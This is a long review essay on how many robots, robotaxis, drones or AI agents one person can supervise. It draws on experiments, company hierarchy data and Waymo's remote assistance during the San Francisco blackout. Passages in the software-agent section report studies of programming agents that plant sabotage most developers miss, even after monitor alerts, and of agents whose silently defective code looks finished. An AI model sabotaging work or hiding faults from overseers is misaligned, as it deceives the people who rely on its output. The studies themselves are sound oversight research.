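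Advice also changes what the operator decides. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first. The research finds that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. So some of the time a recommendation saves may be time the operator would have spent judging. The drone experiment can't show how much, because it measured delays and not whether people were right to let the computer fire.

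### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They took part in OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Teams in the program sent swarms of small drones and wheeled robots through mock towns on army training grounds. In the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person wearing a virtual-reality headset commanded the swarm. The robots had to gather information, find a target and secure it while simulated enemies disabled many of them.

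The commander loaded a mission plan the team had prepared and decided when to start each phase. When the robots found something, the commander could order a search of a particular building or send robots to a suspected target. Software picked the robots from those nearby with the right equipment. The robots planned their own routes, steered around obstacles and flew home when finished, and a fresh drone could take over from one with a low battery.

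So the commander mostly directed groups. The display combined robots with the same task into one unit, and one of the paper's illustrations shows six such groups starting a mission. With a hundred robots in six groups, a person has about as many things to direct as in the earlier drone simulations. The software assigned individual robots to jobs, roughly as a foreman assigns workers.

The team measured workload with sensors on the commander's body and a noise meter. A trained model turned the readings into estimates on a scale where 60 or more meant overload, and 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were in that range. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that commanders crossed the threshold often, but only for a few minutes at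 a time.

The measurement has weaknesses. The model was trained on data from people supervising a simulated aircraft, not a swarm, and the team estimated visual workload with a separate model instead of measuring it. The only two commanders had helped build the system and used it for several hours every week. Other people changed the batteries by hand and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones, so the ratio of robots to staff was well below a hundred to one.

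The task could also continue after a robot was lost, because most of the robots were cheap and interchangeable and the software could send another. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in older studies, workload rose and performance often fell as people took on more ground robots. Adams also said that drones meet fewer obstacles than robots that must deal with curbs. Olsen and Wood's planning robots also benefited when the maze had fewer obstacles. A commander whose robots each carried a patient could not treat any as expendable, and would presumably have to watch each one.

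### Several software agents at once

Experiments on people running several AI agents began to appear in 2026. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), mainly from Microsoft Research, tested a tool for supervising programming agents. The tool helps the user divide the work into tasks that won't conflict, records what each agent has done, and shows on one screen which agents are waiting for an answer.

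Sixteen developers from the company each worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without, in random order. They had 20 minutes per project to finish six tasks.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

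Tasks finished per minute rose by 63%, while the number of agents rose by about 40%, so the extra agents explain only part of the gain. Developers reported fewer clashes between agents and less effort keeping track of them. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

The span of three may be too low, because some of the six tasks depended on each other and most people with the tool ran out of tasks before they ran out of time, which Olsen and Goodrich call task saturation. Nearly all the developers were also new or fairly new to running agents in parallel. But the experiment left out a lot of work, because nobody had to review the code or merge it into the project. Duthu and Willison both found that work piled up at the review stage.

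Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that programming agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (fragments of words) a second, while an adult reads about 5. At those rates, someone who read everything could keep up with about an eighth of one agent. That is a fan-out of less than one, lower than for steering the simplest robots by hand, so anyone who supervises three agents leaves most of the agents' output unread.

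Faulty code from an agent can be harder to notice than a stopped robot, because the agent may look as if it has finished the job correctly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw programming agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. The share of defects they caught varied a great deal from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

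Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers whose agents planted sabotage in the code, and 94% of the developers failed to notice it. Even when a monitoring system warned them outright, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said afterwards that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. The developers in Long and colleagues' own study said they would be comfortable supervising four agents. Because people are so poor at sensing what they have missed, that figure doesn't show how many agents they could actually check, and a 20-minute session without code review couldn't measure that.

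## Company records: how wide spans are and what computers and AI did to them

An experiment lasts minutes or hours, but a firm that gives its managers too many subordinates can suffer the effects for years. Company records therefore show which arrangements firms found worth keeping. Few official records list who reports to whom, so researchers infer a firm's hierarchy from surveys, occupation codes or résumés, each of which measures something slightly different.

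### Counting layers

The economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 American companies, using surveys that the consulting firm Hewitt Associates carried out between 1986 and 1999. They found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, while levels between the chief executive and division heads disappeared. In *Corporate Hierarchy* (2025), Ewens and Giroud point out that these surveys cover only the top of each company. A chief executive's subordinates run whole divisions, so we can infer little from their number about how many machinists a foreman can direct.

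Occupation codes cover the whole firm. Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, used them to sort the employees of French manufacturers into layers. Higher layers typically had fewer people, who earned more, as one would expect in a hierarchy. But the method is coarse. None of the occupation-code studies that Ewens and Giroud reviewed has more than four levels.

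Ewens and Giroud used promotions instead. They used LinkedIn résumés to track how people moved between jobs within each company. Suppose half the people who leave job A go to job B and half to job C, while people in job C move to A only 5% of the time. B and C then probably rank above A. An algorithm searches for the ranking that makes as many moves as possible count as promotions. Jobs that can swap places in the ranking without making it worse form a single layer, because people seem to move sideways between them.

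The final sample has 3,128 American public companies and nearly seven million workers, from 2016 to 2023. The average company has 9.5 layers, the median has eight, and one has 45. LinkedIn covers only about half the headcount of the median company. The method ranks only the largest group of connected jobs in each company, so it may miss a separate division.

These layers can't all be levels of supervision. The median company in the sample has 710 employees. If it had eight levels of command, with one person at the top and the same span throughout, each supervisor would have about 2.4 subordinates. Many of the layers are probably career steps, such as a senior engineer who ranks above an engineer but doesn't supervise one. Ewens and Giroud define a layer by similar duties and rank because they couldn't observe who takes problems to whom. A company could therefore lose a layer in their data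 without any manager gaining a subordinate.

### What another layer does for a human firm

The French manufacturers that expanded a lot added layers, and the average wage then fell in every layer they already had. Those that expanded a little without reorganizing paid higher average wages in every layer. This fits the theory of knowledge hierarchies, in which people need to know less once they have somebody new above them to ask. The averages may have fallen because growing firms hired lower-paid people, without anyone taking a pay cut.

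Caliendo and colleagues also found that a firm was more likely to add a layer when its value added (roughly, sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services) was higher. So layers help human firms grow, but this is not evidence that a layer lets each supervisor direct more people. In the theory, adding a layer narrows the spans of immediate supervisors because their workers then know less.

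Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated how much hierarchy adds to the output of law offices. They used census data on thousands of American offices, including partners' and associates' earnings and the number of associates per partner, to estimate a model in which partners delegate work to associates. They then calculated what the same lawyers would produce if nobody in an office could delegate in this way. Delegation raises output by at least 30%. It also raises the pay of a lawyer at the 95th percentile from 3.7 to 4.8 times the median lawyer's pay.

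The 30% is an estimate from a model. No country has forbidden law partners to delegate, so the effect can't be observed directly. Garicano and Hubbard call it substantial but not dramatic, and attribute its limited size to the variety of lawyers' problems and the need to tailor each solution. Much of an associate's work on one case can't be reused on the next, and the partner has to think about each client separately.

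The 30% figure from law offices also leaves out the benefit of having more workers, which is most of the attraction of a fleet of agents, so it would be too low for AI. It measures only the benefit of dividing work by difficulty. An associate is a lawyer who could have worked alone, so organizing three lawyers into one partner and two associates adds no one to the office. A lawyer who takes on two agents, however, adds two workers.

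*Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, which used the 1992 Census of Services, found that law firms have more associates per partner in larger markets, where lawyers also specialize more. Presumably a specialist in shipping law in a small town wouldn't have enough shipping cases to keep several associates busy. A supervisor's span can therefore be narrow because there is too little suitable work, even when the supervisor has time for more people. Company records don't distinguish this from a span limited by the supervisor's time.

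Among American public companies of similar size in the same industry and year, Ewens and Giroud found that those with more layers earned higher profits relative to their assets but had less revenue per employee. The taller companies also had higher overheads, and Ewens and Giroud read their lower revenue per employee as a sign that they have more managers who don't produce anything directly. An investor would care most about the profits, but output per person matters more if human supervisors are the scarce input. These are correlations, and Ewens and Giroud don't claim that the extra layers caused either difference.

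### Computers that answer questions and computers that carry them

Companies bought software to help people make decisions long before they had chatbots. Garicano's theory implies that the software's effect depends on whom it helps. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador could decide on war and peace because asking the home government took so long. Now that they can phone a minister, ambassadors rarely make major decisions. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because computers give them the information they need.

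Information technology makes it easier for workers to find an answer themselves, and communication technology makes it easier to ask someone else. As in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model, information technology should therefore move decisions down the hierarchy, and communication technology should move them up. Information technology should also widen spans, but communication technology could widen or narrow them.

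Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 their interviewers spoke to each plant manager by telephone for about 45 minutes. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up the tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

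Data on technology came from a marketing company that records what software plants use. Two of the three technologies counted as information technology. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software gives managers live figures on orders, stocks, machine failures and finance in one system. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps production workers and engineers solve problems on the factory floor. The third, the intranet, is a private network linking a company's sites and counted as communication technology. The table shows the main results, with a dash where the main analysis did not pair a technology with an outcome.

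| Technology in the plant | Plant manager decides more without headquarters | Workers decide more without the plant manager | People reporting directly to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | yes | – | – |
| CAD/CAM | – | yes | more |
| Intranet | no, decides less | less, but not statistically significant | fewer, but not statistically significant |

Plants with ERP scored about 0.19 of a standard deviation higher on an index of the plant manager's independence than similar plants without it, and plants with an intranet scored about 0.19 lower. A company that installed both would, on average, leave the plant manager about as independent as before. That may be why computers per worker, a measure many earlier studies used, had no clear effect in this study.

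ERP went with more independence and intranets with less, which helps rule out other explanations. If computers mainly helped plants coordinate with each other, both technologies should have moved decisions down. If they mainly let headquarters monitor plants more closely, both should have moved decisions up. If software had simply automated workers' tasks, CAD/CAM should have left workers with fewer decisions, but they made more. It is also hard to think of a hidden feature of a company, such as unusually good managers, that would explain the results for both ERP and intranets.

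### How much the spans changed

CAD/CAM seems to have a small effect on spans. Bloom and colleagues calculated that if it became 60% more common, the average plant manager's span would rise by 0.4%, which is 0.04 more direct reports for a manager who has ten. A 60% increase is about the size of the gap at the time between the United States and Europe in computer equipment per hour worked.

That figure is an average over all plants, and few of them used CAD/CAM. If one plant in twenty had it, a 60% increase would add only three plants in every hundred. For the overall average to rise 0.4%, the span in each of those three would have to rise about 13%, so a manager with ten direct reports would have about eleven. The software could therefore have had a larger effect in the plants that used it than the average suggests, though there is no sign that spans there came close to doubling.

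The results on spans are also less certain than those on who makes decisions. To test whether ERP made plant managers more independent, Bloom and colleagues used each plant's distance from the headquarters of SAP, the leading ERP supplier, in Walldorf, Germany. Plants nearer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP. Distance predicted only the use of SAP's own systems, which suggests that nearby plants weren't simply keener on software in general. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of data lines, which matter more in industries that rely on intranets. Both checks supported a causal effect on plant managers' independence, though distance predicted ERP use, and line prices predicted intranet use, less strongly than they would have liked.

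Bloom and colleagues had no such check for CAD/CAM, so its link with wider spans is only a correlation. Causation could run the other way, if plant managers with too many subordinates to help buy the software so that those subordinates need less help. For headquarters, they had no direct measure of span. They used whether a company had more than one plant, and found that companies with ERP more often did. This fits the theory, but the measure is crude, because larger companies have more plants for many reasons.

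CAD/CAM seems to have widened spans by letting workers make decisions they would otherwise have brought to the plant manager. A rule that a person must approve every decision would prevent AI agents from widening spans in this way, however well informed they became. The rule would still allow software that only gets questions to the supervisor faster, but such software had no clear effect on spans in the factories. The effect might be larger with agents, because a company can set how often they ask.

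Current AI can both answer a worker's question and summarize the worker's problem for the boss. If the effects that Bloom and colleagues found for older software still hold, a company's main use of AI would determine whether decisions move down to workers or up to the boss.

### Companies that hired for AI

Ewens and Giroud looked for an effect of AI on the layers in their data. They measured how far each company had adopted AI by using data on its job advertisements that Tania Babina and others had compiled. Two of the four measures are the share of advertised jobs that involve AI, under a broad and a narrow definition. The other two depend on how many of the skills in each advertisement are AI skills. A bank would score highly for recruiting machine-learning engineers to assess loans, but would score zero if it bought a chatbot for every manager and advertised no AI jobs.

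They then compared each company with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all companies in a given year and for differences in size. Companies that advertised more for AI skills had fewer layers afterwards, on all four measures. But each result is significant only at the 10% level, which means chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in ten. The four measures come from the same advertisements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be.

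The weak result is unsurprising, because companies rarely change their number of layers. Only 18% did so between 2016 and 2023. The number changed in 3.9% of the roughly 22,000 yearly observations, or about 860 times, and three-quarters of these changes were increases. Companies therefore lost a layer in only a little over 200 cases, across all industries and for all reasons. With so few cases, "fewer layers after adopting AI" may partly mean that companies hiring for AI added layers less often than others did.

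These numbers only partly support the claim that American companies have been getting flatter. The average number of layers fell over the period, but the typical change within a company was to add one layer. Unless the reductions were much larger than the additions, the average must have fallen mainly because the set of companies on the stock market changed.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, measured the flattening differently. They used job advertisements and résumés to find the share of employees at each level of seniority. In companies that invested more in AI, the junior share rose, while the shares in middle management and senior posts fell. These companies also shifted toward more educated workforces, so the junior people they gained may well have been graduates with technical skills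 rather than clerks or machinists.

Managers' share of a company's employees can fall because the company hires junior staff or because it dismisses managers. If a company with 100 managers and 900 junior staff hires 200 more junior staff, that share falls from 10% to just over 8%, and the number of junior staff per manager rises from 9 to 11. Dismissing 18 managers instead would produce almost the same ratio. If the 200 recruits all join one new data department, the average rises, but most managers have as many subordinates as before.

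More recent data suggest that growth is at least part of the explanation. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked 21,559 American firms' spending on generative AI, taken from Ramp's card and bill payment data, to staff records from Revelio Labs. They work for those two companies. Firms that spent most on AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no statistically significant change.

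If entry-level staff grew faster than the total, the rest grew slightly more slowly. Suppose entry-level staff were 40% of employees. The others would then have grown by a little under 9%, and the number of entry-level people for each of them would have risen by about 3%, so a manager with ten entry-level subordinates would now have about 10.3. The heavy spenders were therefore adding staff at both levels, and any flattening was slight. Spending data are closer than job advertisements to what people now mean by adopting AI. But a firm that is already growing has more money for AI and needs more staff, so AI may not have caused the growth.

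### Other reasons a hierarchy gets flatter

Ewens and Giroud say the theory predicts the loss of management layers because AI makes knowledge easier to acquire. But easier communication can make an extra layer worthwhile, so the prediction holds only if AI has worked more like ERP software, which helps people find information, than like an intranet, which helps them communicate. The adoption measure counts job advertisements for specialists, so it doesn't show which kind of tool they built.

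Layoffs could produce the same pattern. A company that has had a bad year may dismiss middle managers to save money and advertise AI jobs to reassure its investors. It then has fewer layers and a higher AI score, although no software has taken over a manager's work. Comparing a company with itself over time accounts for its permanent traits, and allowing for the year accounts for a recession that affects every company, but neither accounts for one company's bad year.

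Companies were also flattening before they had much AI. To explain the trend that Rajan and Wulf found, Maria Guadalupe and Wulf pointed to foreign competition after countries lowered trade barriers, not to computers. Executives under that pressure might want faster decisions or lower overheads whatever software they had. If the same pressure leads them to try AI, comparing adopters with other companies will make AI look responsible for flattening that competition caused.

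A rise in demand can add layers. During the Covid pandemic, American drug makers had to solve a new problem quickly and could expect enormous sales if they succeeded. Ewens and Giroud found that their layers increased by about 4% relative to other companies, and not only because they employed more people. For a company with ten layers, 4% is less than half a layer. If a shock that large moved the average so little, the effect of a few advertisements for data scientists would be hard to detect.

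Companies also usually reorganize much less often than they buy software, so software's effects on their structure take time to appear. Ewens and Giroud cite a study of one services firm where most of the important job titles of 1969 were still important in 1988. Their own data end in 2023, when generative AI had been in wide use for about a year. If AI is going to remove a layer of management from many companies, most of that would happen after 2023. The advertisements they counted mostly concern an earlier kind of AI.

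A better test would resemble the one with Walldorf. Researchers would need something that led some companies but not others to adopt AI, and that had no other connection with their management. They would also need to know how many people report to each manager, which résumés don't show. The simplest version might be an experiment inside one company, which would give some managers an AI assistant, have others wait six months, and let each team grow until its manager objects.

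### Wider on paper

Suppose a manager has eight subordinates and spends two hours a week on each, or 16 hours in total. A reorganization gives the manager 16 subordinates, and the organization chart shows that the span doubled. This could have happened in three ways. The subordinates may now need only one hour each, perhaps because AI answers their easier questions. The manager may be working 16 more hours a week, or have given up other work to find the time. Or the subordinates may still need two hours each but get only one.

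A manager's effective span is the number of people whose work the manager can properly direct. In the first case, it has doubled without taking more of the manager's time. In the second, it has doubled because the manager works evenings or spends less time on other duties. In the third, it is still eight, and the other half of the help comes from colleagues or not at all. Payroll records are the same in all three cases, so they can't show that AI has widened anyone's effective span unless somebody also measures managers' hours and the quality of the work.

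A wider span seems to take up more of a chief executive's own time, which is the second case, or part of it. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, in *Span of Control and Span of Activity*, matched the organization charts of 65 companies with records of how their chief executives spent their working time. Executives with more direct reports spent more time with subordinates and more time in large meetings.

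Large meetings also save executives time. An executive who sees ten people separately for half an hour each spends five hours, but can see them all together in one. Each of the ten then spends an hour in a meeting that may concern them for only six minutes. This would matter much less with AI agents, because an agent that reads an instruction meant mainly for others wastes only a little computing time. But meetings suit announcements better than private problems, and a person still has to deal separately with a problem that only one agent has.

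Bandiera and colleagues studied people at the top, who have assistants and can largely set their own schedules. A shift supervisor who gets eight more subordinates usually can't call more meetings while the production line is running. The third case is therefore more likely lower in the company, where the supervisor's hours are fixed and nobody records the questions that went unanswered.

Supervision can also move to people who don't have the title. When a company removes its team leaders, the most experienced member of each team may go on answering questions, for less pay and with less time to do it. The manager above then has a wide span on the chart, although the work still passes through the same number of people. Spans can also look narrower than they are. Ewens and Giroud cite research on companies that call employees managers to avoid paying them overtime. They think such titles have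 little effect on their own count of layers, because a fake post usually doesn't lead to promotion, but the titles would inflate a simple count of the managers on a payroll.

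## Vehicles and drones supervised remotely: ratios in use and in law

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help cars that are carrying passengers. The assistants work full shifts, unlike the volunteers in the experiments, and a slow answer can hold up an ambulance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how many remote assistants they had, what the assistants could do to a vehicle and how often vehicles needed them. All seven replied, but none disclosed how often its assistants step in, which Markey's office criticized in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Only Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, gave both the size of its fleet and the number of assistants on duty.

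### What an assistant does

Waymo's assistants answer requests from the cars and do not drive them. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a pool of assistants, and the system assigns it to a free assistant certified for that kind of question. The assistant replies with information or a suggested path, and the car's software decides whether to use it. No assistant watches a particular car, and Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that answering a request typically takes seconds, after which the assistant returns to the pool. Some requests only need a check on whether the car is clean or empty, while collisions go to a senior team in the United States.

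This is an unusual form of management by exception, because a car often sends a request when it could have carried on alone, and it keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo wrote that its cars settle the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers. Counting requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people. But an assistant may have spent time on a request before the car settles it, and that time still limits how many cars one assistant can support.

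The other companies mostly describe similar arrangements. Motional's assistants approve a plan the car proposes or suggest another. Tesla's assistants can also steer a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour when everything else has failed, but they can't help another car while doing so.

Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice.

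### How many cars per assistant

According to Waymo (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. This ratio depends greatly on what we count.

Keeping 70 Waymo assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Only part of the fleet is on the road at once, too. It drives about four million miles a week, so if the cars average 15 miles an hour (my assumption), about 1,590 are on the road at a typical moment.

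| What we count | Cars per person |
|---|---|
| Whole fleet, per assistant on duty | 43 |
| Cars on the road, per assistant on duty | about 23 |
| Whole fleet, per assistant employed | about 10 |

The second row is closest to a span of control. At that ratio, an hour of an assistant's time supports about 340 miles of driving, while a taxi driver at the same speed would cover 15 in an hour. These ratios all exclude mechanics, cleaners and roadside crews, and Waymo describes the assistants as a small part of the staff who support its cars.

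In November 2023, Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, told CNBC that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that a car received help every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive at the time, wrote that cars were getting help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one assistant working without pause could serve about 33 cars, so an assistant with 15 to 20 would have been busy about half the time.

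These ratios alone are not enough to show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. Waymo's 43 cars per assistant is more than double Cruise's 15 or 20 from just over two years earlier, but if Cruise was counting cars on the road, the comparable Waymo figure is 23, which is only slightly higher. An assistant with 23 cars that each needed help 3% of the time would be busy about 70% of the time, which is demanding but possible.

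### Miles between requests and seconds per answer

The number of moving cars that one assistant can serve is

$$n = \frac{u\,d}{v\,t},$$

where *d* is the number of miles between a car's requests, *v* its average speed, *t* the assistant's time per request and *u* the share of the time that the assistant is busy. This is Garicano's span formula with a car's miles in place of a worker's problems. The table shows what it gives at 15 miles an hour for assistants who are busy half the time.

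| Miles between requests | 60 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 cars | 20 cars | 40 cars |
| 10 | 20 cars | 40 cars | 80 cars |
| 20 | 40 cars | 80 cars | 160 cars |

Halving either the number of requests per mile or the time each one takes doubles the span. Cruise's figures are near the middle of the top row. Waymo's span of 23 moving cars is consistent with a 30-second request every five or six miles or a one-minute request every 11 or 12 miles.

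Waymo says that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expects this to continue, with staffing to match, but it treats the numbers as trade secrets. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That share doesn't show whether the assistants' total workload rose or fell. If Motional had 100 interactions per thousand miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles, then 6% could mean 16 interactions over the same distance today, 1 of them about an obstacle, or 166, with 10 about obstacles.

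### The evening the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. This caused little trouble when the first lights failed around noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

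Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco explains, so some news reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on. Crews or tow trucks collected the car in most of the other cases.

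The average workload looks manageable. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had taken half a minute of an assistant's time, the total would have been about 58 hours. With 70 assistants on duty, as in February, each would have worked about 50 minutes on these crossings, spread over an afternoon and an evening.

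A backlog still formed. Waymo described a "concentrated spike" in requests, so many probably arrived together. Each request may also have taken much longer than half a minute in streets full of confused drivers, and some assistants would have been busy with other cities or lacked the right certificate. Waymo didn't give the commission waiting times or hourly request counts, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

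Delays can also cause more requests. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that crews might have to free particular cars before others could move. That is difficult if assistants handle each car as a separate case. A queueing model with independent requests leaves out this feedback, because in the model a delay to one request doesn't cause another.

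Meanwhile, dispatchers for the city's emergency services called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, against six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because cars were still in the road.

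Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. I think that is mostly right, although the software's requests for confirmation helped cause the overload. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

Many of the requests had a common cause, so one answer could have settled them. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so every car there has the context it lacked and sends fewer requests. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise.

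### Staffing for the worst hour

Suppose 70 assistants each take half a minute per request, so they can answer 8,400 an hour, and they normally receive 4,200. If requests triple for half an hour, the assistants receive 6,300 in that time and answer 4,200. This leaves a backlog of 2,100, and a car that asks at the end of the surge waits 15 minutes. Clearing the backlog takes another half-hour after requests return to normal. Over the day, the assistants are busy 52% of the time instead of 50%, so a manager who looked only at the daily average would see nothing wrong.

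In this example, the company needs 105 assistants to avoid any backlog, which cuts the span by a third. For the rest of the day, they are busy only a third of the time. Supervision requires this spare time, so the sustainable span depends on the busiest hour that the company is prepared to handle.

A company can reduce that cost by pooling its assistants across cities, as Waymo does, because a blackout in San Francisco doesn't affect Phoenix. Pooling saves less when one event affects every city, such as a faulty software update or a mobile network failure, or when most of the cars are in one city. For a similar reason, San Francisco's agencies want the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet.

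A company can also reduce the demand for remote help. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available if the assistants are overloaded. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, when nobody replies. In both cases, the company loses some business during a surge, but nobody need be in danger as long as the vehicles can reach a safe place to stop.

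Waymo also made its cars ask for help less readily. In the span formula, this raises *z*, the share of cases that machines settle alone, and requires no extra staff. But people also confirm fewer crossings. The change is probably sensible for dark traffic lights, which the cars mostly handled well. If a rule had required human confirmation, Waymo would have had to hire more people or run fewer cars.

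At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company forecasts demand and can add assistants to match. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo's representatives gave no figure for the extra staff it had hired for surges. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) noted that they also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. The average ratio can be calculated from figures Waymo had already published, but the company still has not disclosed the ratio it plans for during a surge, which matters more.

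### What the law limits

According to Markey's office, the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance of robotaxis, so no federal rule limits how many cars one assistant can handle. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings, who ran the four-drone experiment with Mitchell, argued after the blackout that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote help.

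A 2024 California law, AB 1777, sets a response time instead of a ratio. It gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a telephone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The limit does not apply to requests from the cars themselves. To meet the limit, a company needs enough operators for its busiest evening, whatever its ratio is. A fixed ratio could require more operators than necessary on a quiet night and too few in a blackout.

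Drone rules limit how many aircraft one person may fly. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's general rules for small drones, a pilot may fly only one at a time and must keep it in sight. These limits apply however capable the drone is, unless the agency grants a waiver. Delivery companies operate under separate approvals. Wing, which has the same parent company as Waymo, received one in 2019 that allowed a pilot to fly up to five drones at once, according to press reports at the time.

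In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would move much of the responsibility from individual pilots to the companies that operate the drones. Under the simpler of its two kinds of approval, a delivery company could have at most 100 active aircraft. This limit caps the fleet without setting how many drones each person may supervise. A hundred drones might have two supervisors or twenty, and the number of aircraft alone doesn't determine which would be safe.

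### From driving to office work

Shared pools of supervisors and sudden surges in requests for help would matter for any fleet of AI agents. If a supplier changes its invoice format, every agent that processes its invoices may get stuck at once.

But driving is one kind of task, repeated thousands of times a day, so a company can train people for each type of request and test them on recordings of real events. An AI agent in an office may ask about a contract in the morning and a customer complaint in the afternoon, and the supervisor has to read the background before answering. Suppose each agent needs help every 40 minutes. A supervisor who is busy half the time can serve 40 agents if each answer takes 30 seconds, but only four if it takes five minutes. The ratio of 43 robotaxis per supervisor would therefore be a poor guide to offices, even if office agents asked for help no more often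 than cars do.

A car that can't work out how to proceed can usually stop, though stopping in the middle of an intersection causes problems, as it did in San Francisco. An office agent can often stop more safely, because an unfinished report doesn't block emergency vehicles. But some office work is hard to interrupt. An agent that stops after moving half of a company's customer records to a new system may leave both systems unusable.

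It is also much easier to tell whether a car has done its job than whether an office agent has. The company knows whether the passenger arrived, and it must report crashes to the government. Waymo can therefore compare its cars with human drivers over 127 million miles, and it claims 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. That record helps justify having nobody watch each car. Office agents have no equivalent of a crash report, and a mistake in a tax return may be discovered three years later or never. Supervisors of office agents would have to spend time checking finished work, which Waymo's assistants don't do for each trip.

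## People who supervise fleets of software agents

Mistakes by agents that write software are easier to detect than those of other office agents, because a computer can run the code and show whether it works. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats software as an exception for this reason, and notes that only a qualified practitioner can verify an agent's legal work. Programmers can therefore probably direct more agents than most office workers could. However, much of the evidence about programmers comes from companies that sell the agents and have an interest in reporting large numbers.

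### Agents running and agents supervised

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to the company's own count, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the count at slightly over 30,000. Neither report gives the number of people who use the platform, so we can't calculate a span of control.

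If 3,000 people used it (a number I chose for the example), there would be ten agents per user. But agents can run through nights and weekends, while a person works about 40 of the week's 168 hours. On average, about 710 of those users would be at work at any moment, each with about 42 agents.

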